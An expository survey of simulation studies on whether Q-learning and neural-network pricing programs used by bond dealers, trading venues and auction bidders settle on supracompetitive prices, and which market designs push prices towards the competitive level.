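*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) simulates a market much closer to a real request on a bond platform than that of Calvano and colleagues. One client at a time asks two dealers for a price, then buys from the cheaper one or does not buy. Q-learning programs set the dealers' quotes simultaneously and receive no information about the rival's quote, even afterwards.

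### The client, the dealers and the competitive price

The client wants to buy one unit of an asset that is worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. The dealers do not know which when they quote. The client values the asset at

$$v_C = v + L,$$

where *v* is what the asset turns out to be worth and *L* is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 5. *L* stands for the client's private reasons to trade, such as a fund's need to invest new money. The client buys if the lowest quote is no higher than $v_C$. If it buys at price *a*, the dealer with the lowest quote earns *a* − *v*, and dealers with equal quotes split the profit. A dealer with a higher quote earns nothing.

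Because $v_C$ contains *v*, clients buy more often when the asset is worth 4. That is adverse selection, and it makes selling more expensive than it looks. At a price of 2.68, the client buys 60% of the time if the asset is worth 4 and 30% of the time if it is worth 0. Two sales in three therefore hand over an asset worth 4, and the average value of what the dealer sells is 2.68, although the average value of the asset is only 2. A dealer that charged 2 would lose money. The price that just covers this cost solves

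$$a^* = E[v \mid v_C \ge a^*].$$

The competitive benchmark here is the Glosten-Milgrom price of 2.68, named after a 1985 model of market making. No dealer can quote it exactly because the tick is 0.1. The highest price that two fully informed dealers could sustain in a single meeting is 2.8.

Colliard and colleagues also built a version without adverse selection. They replaced *v* in the client's valuation with a separate draw from the same distribution. The client then buys as often as before at any given price, but its decision reveals nothing about the asset, and the competitive price is 2.

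Each program keeps a profit estimate for each of 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9. When it quotes a price, it moves that price's estimate 1% of the way towards the profit it made (α = 0.01). Exploration fades as it did for Calvano and colleagues, but faster (β = 8 × 10⁻⁵), halving about every 8,700 requests. The estimates start at random values between 3 and 6, but no price earns more than about 0.7 per request on average, so each program is bound to try every price before it settles. A run lasts one million requests, and Colliard and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times.

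### Prices stop falling near 5

In all 1,000 runs, the two programs ended on the same price as each other, and that price was above 2.68. The average final price was 4.97, the most common was 4.6, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.73. Prices fell for roughly the first 20,000 requests and then stayed level.

If both dealers quote 5, each earns 0.30 per request. A single owner of both would charge about 6.5 and earn 0.35 on each, so the profit gain at 5 is about 0.87. Calvano and colleagues found almost exactly the same gain for programs that remember past prices. But a dealer that quoted 4.9 against a rival's 5 would earn 0.59, nearly twice the 0.30 it earns by matching the rival's quote.

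Q-learning does not push prices up by itself. In the 2022 version of Colliard, Foucault and Lovo's *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, dealers could quote only whole numbers, and a program with no competitor settled at 6.16 on average, below the monopoly price of 7. With two programs, the one-shot equilibrium prices were 3 and 4, but more than 60% of runs ended at 5, about 20% at 6 and none at 3.

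The programs learned to protect themselves from better-informed clients. Their average half-spread of 2.97 covers the cost of adverse selection several times over. At a price of 5, the asset a dealer sells is worth 2.9 on average, so the dealer makes about 2.1 per sale. Without adverse selection, the programs quoted lower prices but made more on each sale, and this held for every value of σ that Colliard and colleagues tried, from 1 to 9. So the average price without adverse selection was between about 4.1 and 4.97, compared with a competitive price of 2.

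The programs also raised their prices when σ increased, whereas competitive dealers would lower theirs. A higher σ means that clients' private reasons for trading vary more, so a purchase is weaker evidence about the asset's value.

### Why these dealers cannot be colluding tacitly

These programs have no memory of past prices, so they cannot follow a rule for punishing price cuts. They also could not reliably detect a cut, because each program receives only its own profit as feedback. When prices are near 5, clients decline to trade about 70% of the time anyway, so a profit of zero is weak evidence that the rival quoted less.

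The programs can't collude because they have no record of the past and so can't punish anyone. Their learning rule counts only the current request, but Colliard and colleagues point out that adding the value of future requests would not let them collude. The programs would only learn more slowly and end at a higher price.

A lasting price cut would eventually bring the rival's price down too, but neither program can predict this, so their collusion at 5 is a mistake rather than an attempt to avoid that response.

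### Why undercutting stops early

A program never observes the 0.59 that undercutting earns on average. When it quotes 4.9 against a rival's 5, one of three things happens:

- The client does not buy, and the program earns nothing (70% of requests).
- The client buys and the asset is worth 4, so the program earns 0.90 (21%).
- The client buys and the asset is worth 0, so the program earns 4.90 (8%).

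Two thirds of the average profit from quoting 4.9 comes from the rare win of 4.90. A program that tries 4.9 ten times therefore has about a 35% chance of averaging less than the 0.30 it would earn by staying at 5. After a hundred tries, that chance falls to about 1%.

Random exploration gives each price about 90 trials over the whole run, and half of those fall in the first 8,700 requests, when the rival is still quoting mostly at random. So a program first learns how to price against a random rival, and in the whole-number version the best price is then 6. As the rival quotes 6 more often, 5 becomes the better price, and then 4. Each step down needs new evidence, while the programs explore less and less.

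The evidence also gets weaker as the price falls. The payoff formula gives these figures for a dealer that cuts its price by one tick:

| Both dealers quote | Each earns | A dealer that cuts by 0.1 earns | Standard deviation of that profit | Trials needed, relative to a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.24 | about 130 |

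The gain from undercutting shrinks to almost nothing, while the noise barely changes. The last step is much harder because the number of trials needed to tell a real gain from luck grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gain. A fully informed dealer would not need these trials and would undercut for any gain, however small.

Noise also explains why the two programs end on the same price. Quoting above the rival always earns zero, so a program quickly learns not to do it. Matching the rival halves every win and loss, which cuts the variance to a quarter of what it is when undercutting. Undercutting has the noisiest payoff, so it takes the longest to learn.

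A dealer program also has more trouble learning to undercut when its rival is learning at the same time. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's quote at 5 for the whole run, the other program eventually learned to undercut it. Its average price reached 4.9 after 46,043 requests, and 4.9 was the most common final price.

Colliard and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the programs make less per sale under adverse selection. At a quote of 4.9, the variance of profit is 1.78 with adverse selection and 2.93 without it, because informed clients mostly buy when the asset is worth 4, which makes the dealer's large gain rarer. The lower variance should make undercutting easier to learn.

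This part of the account is less convincing. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the average gain from undercutting is also larger without adverse selection. At a common price of 5 it is 0.42 instead of 0.29, which more than makes up for the extra noise. Undercutting from 5 should therefore be easier to learn without adverse selection, and the programs did end at lower prices in that setting. They made more per sale because their costs were lower by even more. The signal-to-noise account explains well why the programs stop short of the competitive price, but it does not by itself explain the difference between the settings with and without adverse selection.

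### More dealers and more exploration

Spreads fell gradually as Colliard and colleagues added dealers, up to ten. With whole-number prices, the markup came close to zero only with ten dealers, though in theory two are enough. The learning account predicts this gradual decline, because a dealer that shares the trade with more rivals has less to lose by undercutting the shared price. When five dealers quote 5, each earns 0.12, but one that lowers its quote to 4.9 earns 0.59. The profit from sharing also varies less when each dealer's share is smaller.

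Tacit collusion also gets harder with more sellers, so falling spreads as dealers join fit either explanation. Clients on the platform that Fermanian and colleagues studied could ask at most six dealers. Under either explanation, these results suggest that asking six would lower the price, but not to the competitive level.

More exploration also lowers prices. These are the average final prices when both dealers use the same settings:

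| Learning rate α | Exploration fades slowly (β = 5 × 10⁻⁶) | Baseline (β = 8 × 10⁻⁵) | Exploration fades quickly (β = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.37 | 5.73 | 5.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.11 | 5.03 | 5.07 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.34 |

At the baseline learning rate, fading out random exploration more slowly gives each price about 1,400 random trials instead of 90 and lowers the average price from 5.03 to 4.11, which is still far above 2.68. Prices became much more competitive when Colliard and colleagues had the programs always explore in at least 5% of requests and replaced the 1% updating rule with a plain average of all past profits. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

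Real dealers could not train for this long on live requests. At one request every five minutes of the trading day, a million requests would take about 40 years. The first 20,000, after which prices stopped falling, would take less than a year. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, suggests that competitive pricing might take billions of trades.

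### Firms that choose their own learning settings

Colliard and colleagues tested whether a firm could profit by switching to a program that might learn to undercut. They let one dealer use each of eight other combinations of α and β while its rival kept the baseline. Changing α always lowered the dealer's profit. With α at 0.001, for example, it earned 0.10 per request instead of 0.28. Changing only β, the speed at which exploration faded, made no reliably detectable difference to profit in 1,000 runs.

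A program that learns faster undercuts its rival and wins all the trades for a while. The rival then earns nothing, tries other prices and catches up, and the two share the trades at a lower price than before. Over a million requests, the faster program loses more from the lower price than it gained early on. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*, conclude that slower programs can be a way to commit to high prices.

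They then repeated the test for all 81 pairs of settings and found five in which neither dealer would clearly profit from switching. The average prices in these five pairs range from 4.11 to 5.07, and none is near the competitive price. At the low end, both dealers explore slowly, so the exercise does not show that firms will choose programs that explore little.

A mistake can also become more deliberate when a firm chooses its software. A firm that keeps a slow program because it expects a faster one to lower its rival's prices is reasoning much as a tacit colluder does, even though its program cannot reason this way.

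Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets"*, raises the more basic problem that a person who understood the market would always beat the program in this setting, so it is hard to see why a firm would use one. Colliard and colleagues did let a fully informed dealer compete with a Q-learning program, in a smaller market with whole-number prices from 2 to 8. Two Q-learning programs in that market settle on 4. The informed dealer could undercut the program every time and drive it out of the market, but it did better by quoting the monopoly price of 7 most of the time. Occasionally it quoted 8 and shared the trade, to keep the program's estimate for 8 high. The informed dealer was quoting 7 at the end of 988 of 1,000 runs.

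A clever competitor therefore does not necessarily help the client, who pays 7 instead of 4. But this strategy requires the informed dealer to know the program's quotes and even its estimates, neither of which it would know on a platform with sealed quotes.

### Rising costs, falling costs and rare situations

After a million requests the programs have almost stopped exploring, but they still update the estimate for the price they are quoting. This makes them react differently to good and bad news.

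Colliard and colleagues widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from 4 to 7 for 1,000 requests, which raises the cost of adverse selection. The average half-spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred requests and fell only gradually after the gap returned to 4. When they narrowed the gap to 1 instead, the programs did not change their quotes.

Suppose both dealers quote 5 and the asset is still worth 2 on average. The wider gap cuts each dealer's profit from 0.30 to 0.09 per request. After 100 requests, the old estimate for 5 makes up only 37% of the new one, so the estimate soon drops below that for some higher price, and the program switches. The narrower gap raises the profit to 0.40. Competitive dealers would pass the saving on to clients, but the higher profit only raises the program's estimate for 5, so it keeps quoting 5. Economists call this pattern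 of prices rising faster than they fall "rockets and feathers". It also occurs in some ordinary product markets, so finding it in real quotes would not prove that learning programs set them.

The programs also did worse in situations they met less often. In an extension, two clients arrive one after the other before the asset's value is revealed, and the programs can base the second client's price on whether the first one bought. A purchase suggests that the asset is worth 4, so the competitive price for the second client rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The programs raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80. If the first client did not buy, the competitive price falls clearly, but the programs barely lowered theirs. Only about 30% of first clients buy at a price of 4.80, and the programs split those cases further by how much each dealer sold, so they had little experience with each case.

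This is a bad sign for corporate bonds, many of which hardly trade. A program that learned each bond separately would almost always face situations it had rarely seen. Dealers would presumably pool what they learn across similar bonds, but the simulation does not cover this.

### Dealers that learn from prices they did not quote

Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025), in *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making*, study almost the same problem and conclude that the result depends on how the program is built. In their model, the asset is worth 98 or 102. The client knows the value with probability 0.3 and otherwise buys or sells at random, whatever the price. Competitive dealers would sell at 100.6.

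Basic Q-learning programs in this market end up charging at least 102, a price at which a dealer can never lose money. Any lower price sometimes produces a loss, and after enough unlucky requests in a row, the program's estimated profit at that price turns negative. Once exploration has ended, the program never quotes that price again, so only prices of 102 or more remain in the long run. Guarino and colleagues prove this and also show it in simulations. Informed clients have nothing to gain at these prices, and trading continues only because the other clients trade at any price. With better-chosen learning settings, prices are less extreme but stay well above 100.6.

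This may also explain why prices in the figures from Colliard and colleagues do not fall far below 4. Their asset is worth at most 4, so 4 is the lowest price that cannot lose money. In the table of settings above, faster learning and longer exploration bring the price down towards 4.00, and no pair of identical programs ends clearly below that. Some mismatched pairs do, but only down to 3.86. The pattern suggests that noise keeps the programs well above 4, while arithmetic that resembles a fear of losses keeps them from going much below it.

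Guarino and colleagues then had the programs update their estimates for more than the price they quoted. A dealer that sells at 101 can infer that it would also have sold at 100.9, so it updates its estimates for the lower prices too. The programs also get basic information about the other quotes. With this counterfactual updating and a learning rate that shrinks over time, prices converge to the competitive level. The programs do not need to explore, because each request gives them information about prices they did not quote. Against a dealer that keeps its price fixed and too high, such a program undercuts and takes all the business, whereas the basic program never trades.

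The idea is close to the synchronous learning that Asker and colleagues studied. Guarino and colleagues add that it works even when clients know more than dealers, and they prove that it leads to competitive prices.

*AI-Driven Liquidity Provision in OTC Financial Markets* (Cartea, Chang, Mroczka and Oomen, 2022) examined dealers' bandit programs, like those of Colliard and colleagues, without this change. It found pseudo-collusion, meaning high prices that merely look coordinated, unlikely in practice. Later simulations by Colliard and colleagues suggest otherwise, since every baseline run ended above the competitive price.

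Clients in the study by Cartea and colleagues know no more about the asset than dealers do, but this can hardly explain the difference, because Colliard and colleagues found larger margins when clients had no such advantage. The choice of algorithm is a more likely reason. Cartea and colleagues compared several families of learning algorithms, while Colliard and colleagues deliberately used one simple, common kind. The disagreement is therefore partly about which programs dealers use, and firms keep that secret.

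### What sealed quotes hide

Sealed quotes make it very hard for dealer programs to learn to punish rivals for undercutting, but simulations by Colliard and colleagues show that this is not enough to protect clients. The simulated dealers know as little about each other's quotes as any rule could ensure, yet their profits are still close to a monopolist's.

On a bond platform, sealed quotes also keep a losing dealer from learning how far it would have had to lower its price to win, which is the information that made the programs of Guarino and colleagues competitive. The winner mostly learns from the cover price how much more it could have charged.

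Dealers can partly make up for not seeing the winning quote by looking at the composite price, testing lower quotes on a small share of requests, or estimating from past requests how often each quote wins. Each method gives a program some of the information it needs for counterfactual updating. Human traders with a model of the market also start with far more knowledge than programs given only a list of prices. The markup in the simulations is therefore probably at the upper end of what sealed quotes alone would cause. Publishing the winning quote after each trade would give losing dealers the missing information, but it would also give every dealer the record it needs to punish a price cut.

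## Dealers with inventories and venues that steer orders

In the simulations by Colliard and colleagues, a dealer booked its profit or loss on each request and started the next one afresh, whereas real dealers carry inventory from one trade to the next. A dealer that has just bought bonds from a client loses money if the price falls before it can sell them, so it lowers both its buying and its selling price to attract buyers and discourage more sellers. A dealer that has sold bonds it does not own raises both. Dealers with different inventories therefore want different trades, and the one most eager for a trade has an extra reason to undercut the others. This might make high prices harder to sustain.

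### Learning to quote with an inventory

Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, tested this with neural networks. Requests to buy and to sell arrive at random, and each goes to every dealer. Each dealer chooses separate half-spreads for selling and buying based on its inventory. According to Xiong's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets*, a dealer can hold or owe at most 5 units and pays a running cost that grows with the square of its inventory.

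Each dealer trains two networks. The "actor" turns the dealer's inventory into quotes. The "critic" estimates the long-run profit from those quotes, and training adjusts the actor towards quotes with higher estimates. Neither network receives information about a rival's quotes, inventory or profit.

Cont and Xiong compare the result with two benchmarks. The first is the Nash equilibrium in quoting rules rather than single quotes, which Xiong computes by repeatedly finding each dealer's best rule against its rivals' latest rules until the rules stop changing. The second is the joint optimum, the rules that maximise the dealers' combined profit. Its quotes depend on every dealer's inventory, because a cartel would want each request to go to the dealer that can best use the trade. Dealers that see only their own inventory could not copy it exactly.

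In this model, with five or ten competitive dealers, a dealer at its inventory limit quotes a negative half-spread, which means it gives up money to get rid of its position.

The learned spreads ended strictly above the Nash level, which Cont and Xiong call tacit collusion. Xiong explains that the term here refers only to prices. These networks have no memory of past quotes, so the high spreads are at most collusion by mistake.

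Even that may be too strong, because the benchmark and the training simulation use different rules for when a client trades. In the benchmark with two dealers, a dealer that quotes a half-spread *x* against a rival's average of *m* wins a request with probability

$$f(x,m) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{-m}+e^{x}}.$$

If both dealers quote 0.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent), clients reject both on about 87% of requests. For training, Xiong rescales the probabilities so that one of the dealers always wins, however wide the quotes, and presents this as a simplification. A dealer that widens its quote then loses trades only to its rival.

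This change raises the competitive price. Ignoring inventory costs, the formula implies that two fully informed dealers meeting once would quote about 0.7 in the benchmark and about 1.1 in the training simulation. Part of the gap that Cont and Xiong interpret as collusion would therefore appear even if the networks had learned to compete perfectly. The networks also start with high quotes because Xiong first trains them to copy a dealer with no competitors. They then explore in at most 5% of rounds.

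### From two dealers to 32

An earlier and simpler model in Xiong's thesis has no inventories, but it gives learned spreads for many different numbers of dealers. Clients trade less as the best spread widens, so that a best spread of *s* brings in revenue of

$$F(s) = \frac{10\,s}{1+e^{s/2}}$$

per round. The dealers with the lowest spread share this revenue, and each of them pays a fixed cost of 0.5 for that round. Revenue peaks at a spread of 2.56, which is the joint optimum, and the competitive benchmark is 0.10. After each round, every dealer learns what the lowest spread was. On the bond platforms described earlier, a losing dealer would not know this.

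Xiong trained the dealers for 75,000 rounds and repeated each setting 50 times, except the 32-dealer market, which ran only once. The last two columns of the table follow from the revenue formula and the fixed cost.

| Dealers | Learned spread | Revenue as a share of the maximum | Spread at which all dealers could share the trade without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62 | 89% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 73% | 0.45 |
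| 8 | 0.87 | 61% | 1.09 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 39% | none |
| 32 | 1.48 | 86% | none |

The spread fell as the number of dealers grew, but with 32 dealers it jumped back almost to its level with two. Xiong explains that only a few of the 32 learned to earn anything, so the market worked as if it had only those few. The fixed cost makes this hard to avoid, because even at the best possible spread, revenue covers the costs of only eleven dealers.

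The fixed cost also makes the competitive benchmark very hard to reach. A spread of 0.10 covers the cost of only one dealer, so that dealer has to do all the trading while the others quote slightly more and earn nothing. Identical programs that learn at the same time are unlikely to settle into such unequal roles. With two or four dealers, the learned spread is still supracompetitive, because it is far above what all of them need to break even, but with eight or more the term means little.

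Xiong suggests that platforms send each request to perhaps 8 to 16 dealers and no more. The lower end of that range fits the results of Colliard and colleagues, in which spreads fell steadily as the number of dealers rose to ten. The upper limit is based on one run in a market that could not support that many dealers.

Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, also doubts that adding dealers solves the problem. Han's Q-learning dealers have no memory and choose spreads at random, with higher-rated spreads more likely. Han proves that such dealers need not settle on the lowest spread, however many there are. The lowest spread may bring a dealer little extra profit. In one example, two dealers that both charge 0.80 earn 0.40 each, and one that cuts its spread to 0.41 earns only 0.01 more. If the dealers favour 0.80 at first, they may never leave it. Adding a penalty for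 changes in inventory made high spreads more likely in some of Han's games and less likely in others, so inventories do not reliably protect clients.

### Do the dealers react to one another?

In the market without inventories, Xiong's dealers can respond to a price cut because they see the lowest spread of the previous round. The trained dealers gave more weight to that spread than to their own last quote. Xiong also ran a deviation test after the market settled.

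With four and eight dealers, the rivals also cut their spreads, and then all the dealers returned to the old level. With two and sixteen, the rivals at first quoted slightly wider spreads, but the market still returned to the old level. Xiong likens this dynamic to reward and punishment. But the spread was highest with two dealers, where the rival at first widened its spread instead of punishing the cut. The dealers also reached the same final spread from every starting point, so their return to the old level is little evidence of punishment, as in the test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

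The thesis also looks at mixed populations, using a model in which a dealer with an inventory faces a very large crowd of other dealers. When all of them learned, their spreads ended wider than in equilibrium. When a single learner faced dealers that already quoted competitively, it learned quotes closer to theirs. That is encouraging for a market where only some dealers use learning programs, but the mixture is a narrow one because the other dealers never adapted to the learner.

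### A study that found no collusion

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*. Their dealers also manage inventories with neural networks and cannot see their rivals' quotes or holdings. The researchers first trained a single dealer in a market that another program made as difficult as possible. They then stopped that dealer's learning and trained several new dealers against it. One sought its own profit, and another earned a reward whenever its rival lost money.

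| Dealers in the market | Average spread | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker alone | 4.19 | 437 |
| Two copies of the profit-seeker | 4.24 | 219 and 223 |
| Profit-seeker and the dealer rewarded for its losses | 3.65 | 105 and 234 |

Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion when the profit-seeker met the dealer it had trained against. The two quoted different prices, built up different inventories and often traded with different customers. The researchers suggest that the dealers could not collude because the asset's price moved at random and no dealer could influence it. This explanation is weak because the asset's price also moves at random in Cont and Xiong's model, and dealers who collude do so on the spread, which they control.

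Differences in design explain more of the disagreement:

- Wang and colleagues calculate neither a competitive nor a joint-profit benchmark, so nobody can tell whether a spread of 4.2 is high.
- Their dealers trained in turn against a rival that no longer changed, so they never adapted to each other as the dealers of Cont and Xiong did.
- They look for dealers that behave alike, while Cont and Xiong look only at the size of the spread.
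- Customers accepted almost any quote. Dealers filled at least 99.7% of orders in every pairing and divided them according to how tight their quotes were.

In the table, adding a second identical dealer did not lower the spread, and the two together earned about as much as one did alone. The dealer rewarded for its rival's losses quoted a much tighter spread and earned 234, about 6% more than a copy of the profit-seeker earned in the same position. A profit-seeker could apparently have earned more by cutting its spread but had not learned to do so. The difference is small compared with the variation between test runs, so this is only a hint of collusion by mistake.

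### Platforms that give price cutters more exposure

If dealers do not learn to undercut, a venue could make undercutting more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies this idea for online shops, where the platform decides which products customers see. In the simplest version, the platform shows each customer only the cheapest few.

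If the sellers compete, they have to cut their prices to cost to be shown. Customers have less choice, but they still gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. If the sellers collude, the rule helps only when they are impatient. A seller that undercuts gets all the customers for one round, but its rivals can win them back by undercutting it in the next. When the platform shows only one of *n* products, the sellers can sustain the cartel price if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is the usual condition. Programs that value the future highly easily meet it. The cartel then lowers its price a little because fewer products are shown, but customers lose more from the smaller choice than they gain from the lower price.

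Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on two Q-learning sellers with δ = 0.95 in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. When the platform showed only the cheaper product, prices fell by 7%, but customers were about 7% worse off. When the two products were much more alike, prices fell by 8% and customers were 35% better off, because they lost little by seeing only one. A bond is the same whichever dealer sells it, so a bond client would lose no variety. But a client who trades with the dealer offering the best quote is already applying the rule. The dealers simulated by Colliard and colleagues charged far more than the competitive price under it.

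The second version gives the cheapest seller a lasting advantage. That seller keeps all the customers in later rounds as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In the earlier example, two sellers with a cost of 6 try to hold the price at 10 and share a profit of 4 per round. Suppose the margin is 8. One seller first quotes 9 and earns 3. It then quotes 8 and earns 2 in every later round, because a rival could win the customers back only by quoting less than zero. In total, it earns 1 more than its half of the cartel's profit, however patient it is. Either seller could do this, and the cartel cannot give both of them more than half of the profit.

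Johnson and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, the price falls to cost for any δ below 1. Their programs also responded strongly to this rule, and the gains to customers sometimes exceeded 75%. The rule would be harder to apply to dealers, whose costs change from minute to minute. A dealer that widened its quote because the market had become riskier would lose its advantage even though its reason was legitimate.

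### A venue that announces its rewards in advance

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, designed a rule meant to allow for risk. In their market, ten learning dealers choose half-spreads of 1 to 7 ticks. The market switches between low-risk periods, when the asset's price hardly moves, and high-risk periods, when it moves about five times as much. Normally the venue gives each dealer a tenth of customers' orders regardless of its quote.

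From recent price movements, the venue calculates how likely it is that the market is in a low-risk period. If the score is high enough and the venue has not intervened too often recently, it announces a strength *u* between 0 and 1 before the dealers quote. This happens in about one decision in five. After the dealers have quoted, dealer *i* receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{1-\varphi u}{N} + \varphi u\,\frac{e^{-\kappa(s_i - s_{\min})}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa(s_j - s_{\min})}}$$

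of the orders. Here $s_i$ is its half-spread, $s_{\min}$ is the tightest half-spread, *N* is 10, φ is 0.5 and κ is 4. The venue divides one part of the orders equally and steers the rest towards tight quotes. With *u* = 0.8, a dealer that undercuts its nine rivals by three ticks receives 46% of the orders, and each rival receives 6%.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the timing of the rule's announcements mattered once the dealers had adapted. They trained 20 populations of dealers without the rule. Each population then adapted twice from that same starting point, once to the rule as designed and once to a version that announced the same strengths at random times.

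| Period | Half-spread paid, rule as designed (ticks) | Half-spread paid, random timing (ticks) | Change in customers' total cost (ticks × units traded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6.307 | 6.347 | −48 |
| High risk | 6.440 | 6.309 | +66 |
| All | 6.351 | 6.342 | +18 |

Customers in low-risk periods saved 0.040 tick per unit under the designed timing compared with random timing, and this held in all 20 populations. Customers in high-risk periods paid more, because the designed rule placed only 9% of the announcements in those periods, compared with about 19% under random timing, which gave dealers less reason to quote tightly when risk was high. Overall, customers paid slightly more and dealers earned slightly more. A venue should prefer the designed timing only if it cares at least 1.38 times as much about a cost in low-risk periods as about the same cost in high-risk periods.

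Wu and colleagues then broke parts of the rule, one at a time, and let the dealers adapt again. When dealers saw the previous announcement instead of the current one, low-risk costs rose by 0.034 tick, which removed most of the gain. When the venue gave each dealer the share that another dealer's quote had earned, costs rose by 0.224 tick. The total amount of steering stayed the same, but a dealer no longer gained by quoting tightly.

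The savings are tiny compared with the problem. Customers still paid about 6.3 ticks when the widest quote allowed was 7, and in low-risk periods almost none of that covered the dealers' risks. The result was also less certain when the dealers retrained all of their networks: one learning method gave a larger gain, in nine of ten populations, while another gave none that Wu and colleagues could distinguish from zero. With the first method, they could also compare the rule with no rule. Most of the reduction came from rewarding tight quotes in some periods, and choosing the right periods added a little more.

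In a deviation test, Wu and colleagues forced one dealer to undercut the others for a short time. Rivals barely changed their quotes, and the dealer lost no orders afterwards. This is consistent with the dealers not having learned to punish undercutting, though rivals had little power to punish anyone when the venue mostly divided the orders equally.

The equal division also limits how far the results apply to bond platforms. Dealers there already win or lose the whole trade on their quotes, whereas most of the simulated dealers had no such incentive outside the announced periods. When Wu and colleagues let 5% or 10% of orders follow tight quotes at all times, the designed timing lowered the overall cost, but by less than 0.01 tick. They did not test a market in which most orders already go to the best quote, where a venue would have few extra orders to offer as a reward.

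## Sealed bids in first-price and second-price auctions

A venue can also influence prices without steering orders, by changing what the winner pays or what the losers learn afterwards. Most experiments on these rules simulate auctions for advertising space, where the programs are buyers and collusion means bidding too little.

### Low bids and high quotes

In a first-price auction, a buyer that values an item at 1 and wins it with a bid of 0.30 earns 0.70. A dealer earns the same by selling an item that cost it nothing for 0.70. If the client will pay up to 1, every bid *b* has a matching quote of 1 − *b*, and outbidding a rival by one tick is equivalent to undercutting it by one tick.

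In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. An RFQ works the same way, because the winning dealer trades at its own quote. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under the equivalent rule on a bond platform, the client would trade with the dealer that gave the best quote, but at the cover price, which is the second-best quote.

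Under the second-price rule, a fully informed bidder's best choice is to bid what the item is worth to it, because its own bid never sets the price it pays. Bidding less only risks losing auctions it would have liked to win, and bidding more only risks winning at a loss. The choice is much more complicated under the first-price rule, where the best bid depends on what the rivals do.

### Two programs bidding for an item worth 1

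In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) used Q-learning programs to compare first-price and second-price auctions. Two programs bid against each other in repeated auctions for an item that both value at 1. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The higher bid wins, with ties broken at random, and the winner earns 1 minus the price.

Each program keeps one estimate for each of the 19 bids and no record of past auctions. It observes only whether it won and what it earned. The learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. The programs initially explore at random in 2.5% of auctions, and this share falls over time. They also explore without random choices because all their estimates start too high.

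If the programs competed perfectly, both would bid 0.95 and earn 0.025 each per auction. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) notes that 0.90 is also stable under the first-price rule. A bidder that moved from 0.90 to 0.95 would win twice as often at half the margin, so it would earn no more. The tick had the same effect in the example with a cost of 6, where quotes of 7 and 8 were stable.

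Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each and discarded the few that did not settle. Under the second-price rule, both programs always ended up bidding 0.95. Under the first-price rule, they also ended up with equal bids, but these varied widely from run to run. The seller received 0.24 per auction on average, which gave the programs a profit gain of about 79%, not far below the 85% that Calvano and colleagues found for sellers with memory.

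The theory of repeated games does not predict such a gap. If two bidders agree to bid 0.05 and threaten to bid 0.95 forever after any deviation, the threat deters deviation on this bid grid when the discount factor is at least 0.49 under the first-price rule and 0.51 under the second-price rule. Bidders as patient as these programs could therefore collude under either rule. But programs without memory cannot make such a threat, so their low bids must have another cause.

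### Outbidding by one tick

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose two programs, A and B, both bid 0.30 in first-price auctions.

1. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 per auction on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, both estimates for 0.30 settle near 35.
2. A explores 0.35, wins for certain and earns 0.65. After enough such trials, its estimate for 0.35 passes 35, and A switches to that bid.
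3. B now loses every auction. Its estimate for 0.30 sinks until some other bid looks better, and B starts to try alternatives.
4. If B tries 0.60, it wins, but further trials teach it that 0.40 also wins and costs less. If B tries 0.35, the two programs tie again.
5. At 0.35, each earns only 0.325 per auction, which is worth 32.5 in the long run. A's estimate for 0.30 is still about 35, because A has hardly used that bid since, and B's has fallen only a little. Both programs drift back towards 0.30, and if they try it at about the same time, they settle there again.

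Under the second-price rule, every bid A makes above B's 0.30 wins at a price of 0.30 and earns 0.70, so A has no reason to stop at 0.35 and may end up at 0.80. B then has to bid above 0.80 to win, and the next tie comes at a much higher bid.

The two auctions also create different incentives once both programs bid 0.95. If B tries a bid of 0.50 in a second-price auction, A pays only 0.50 and gains nothing by changing its bid. In a first-price auction, A would earn 0.05 by staying at 0.95 and 0.45 by moving to 0.55, so it lowers its bid too.

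Banchio and Skrzypacz call the low bids tacitly collusive, but "collusion by mistake" is a closer label because neither program plans a punishment. The label doesn't fit perfectly, since the programs repeatedly learn that outbidding the rival is profitable. Their mistake is keeping an outdated estimate of what the old bid earns, formed when the rival was bidding the same. If both programs return to the old bid together, the estimate becomes accurate again.

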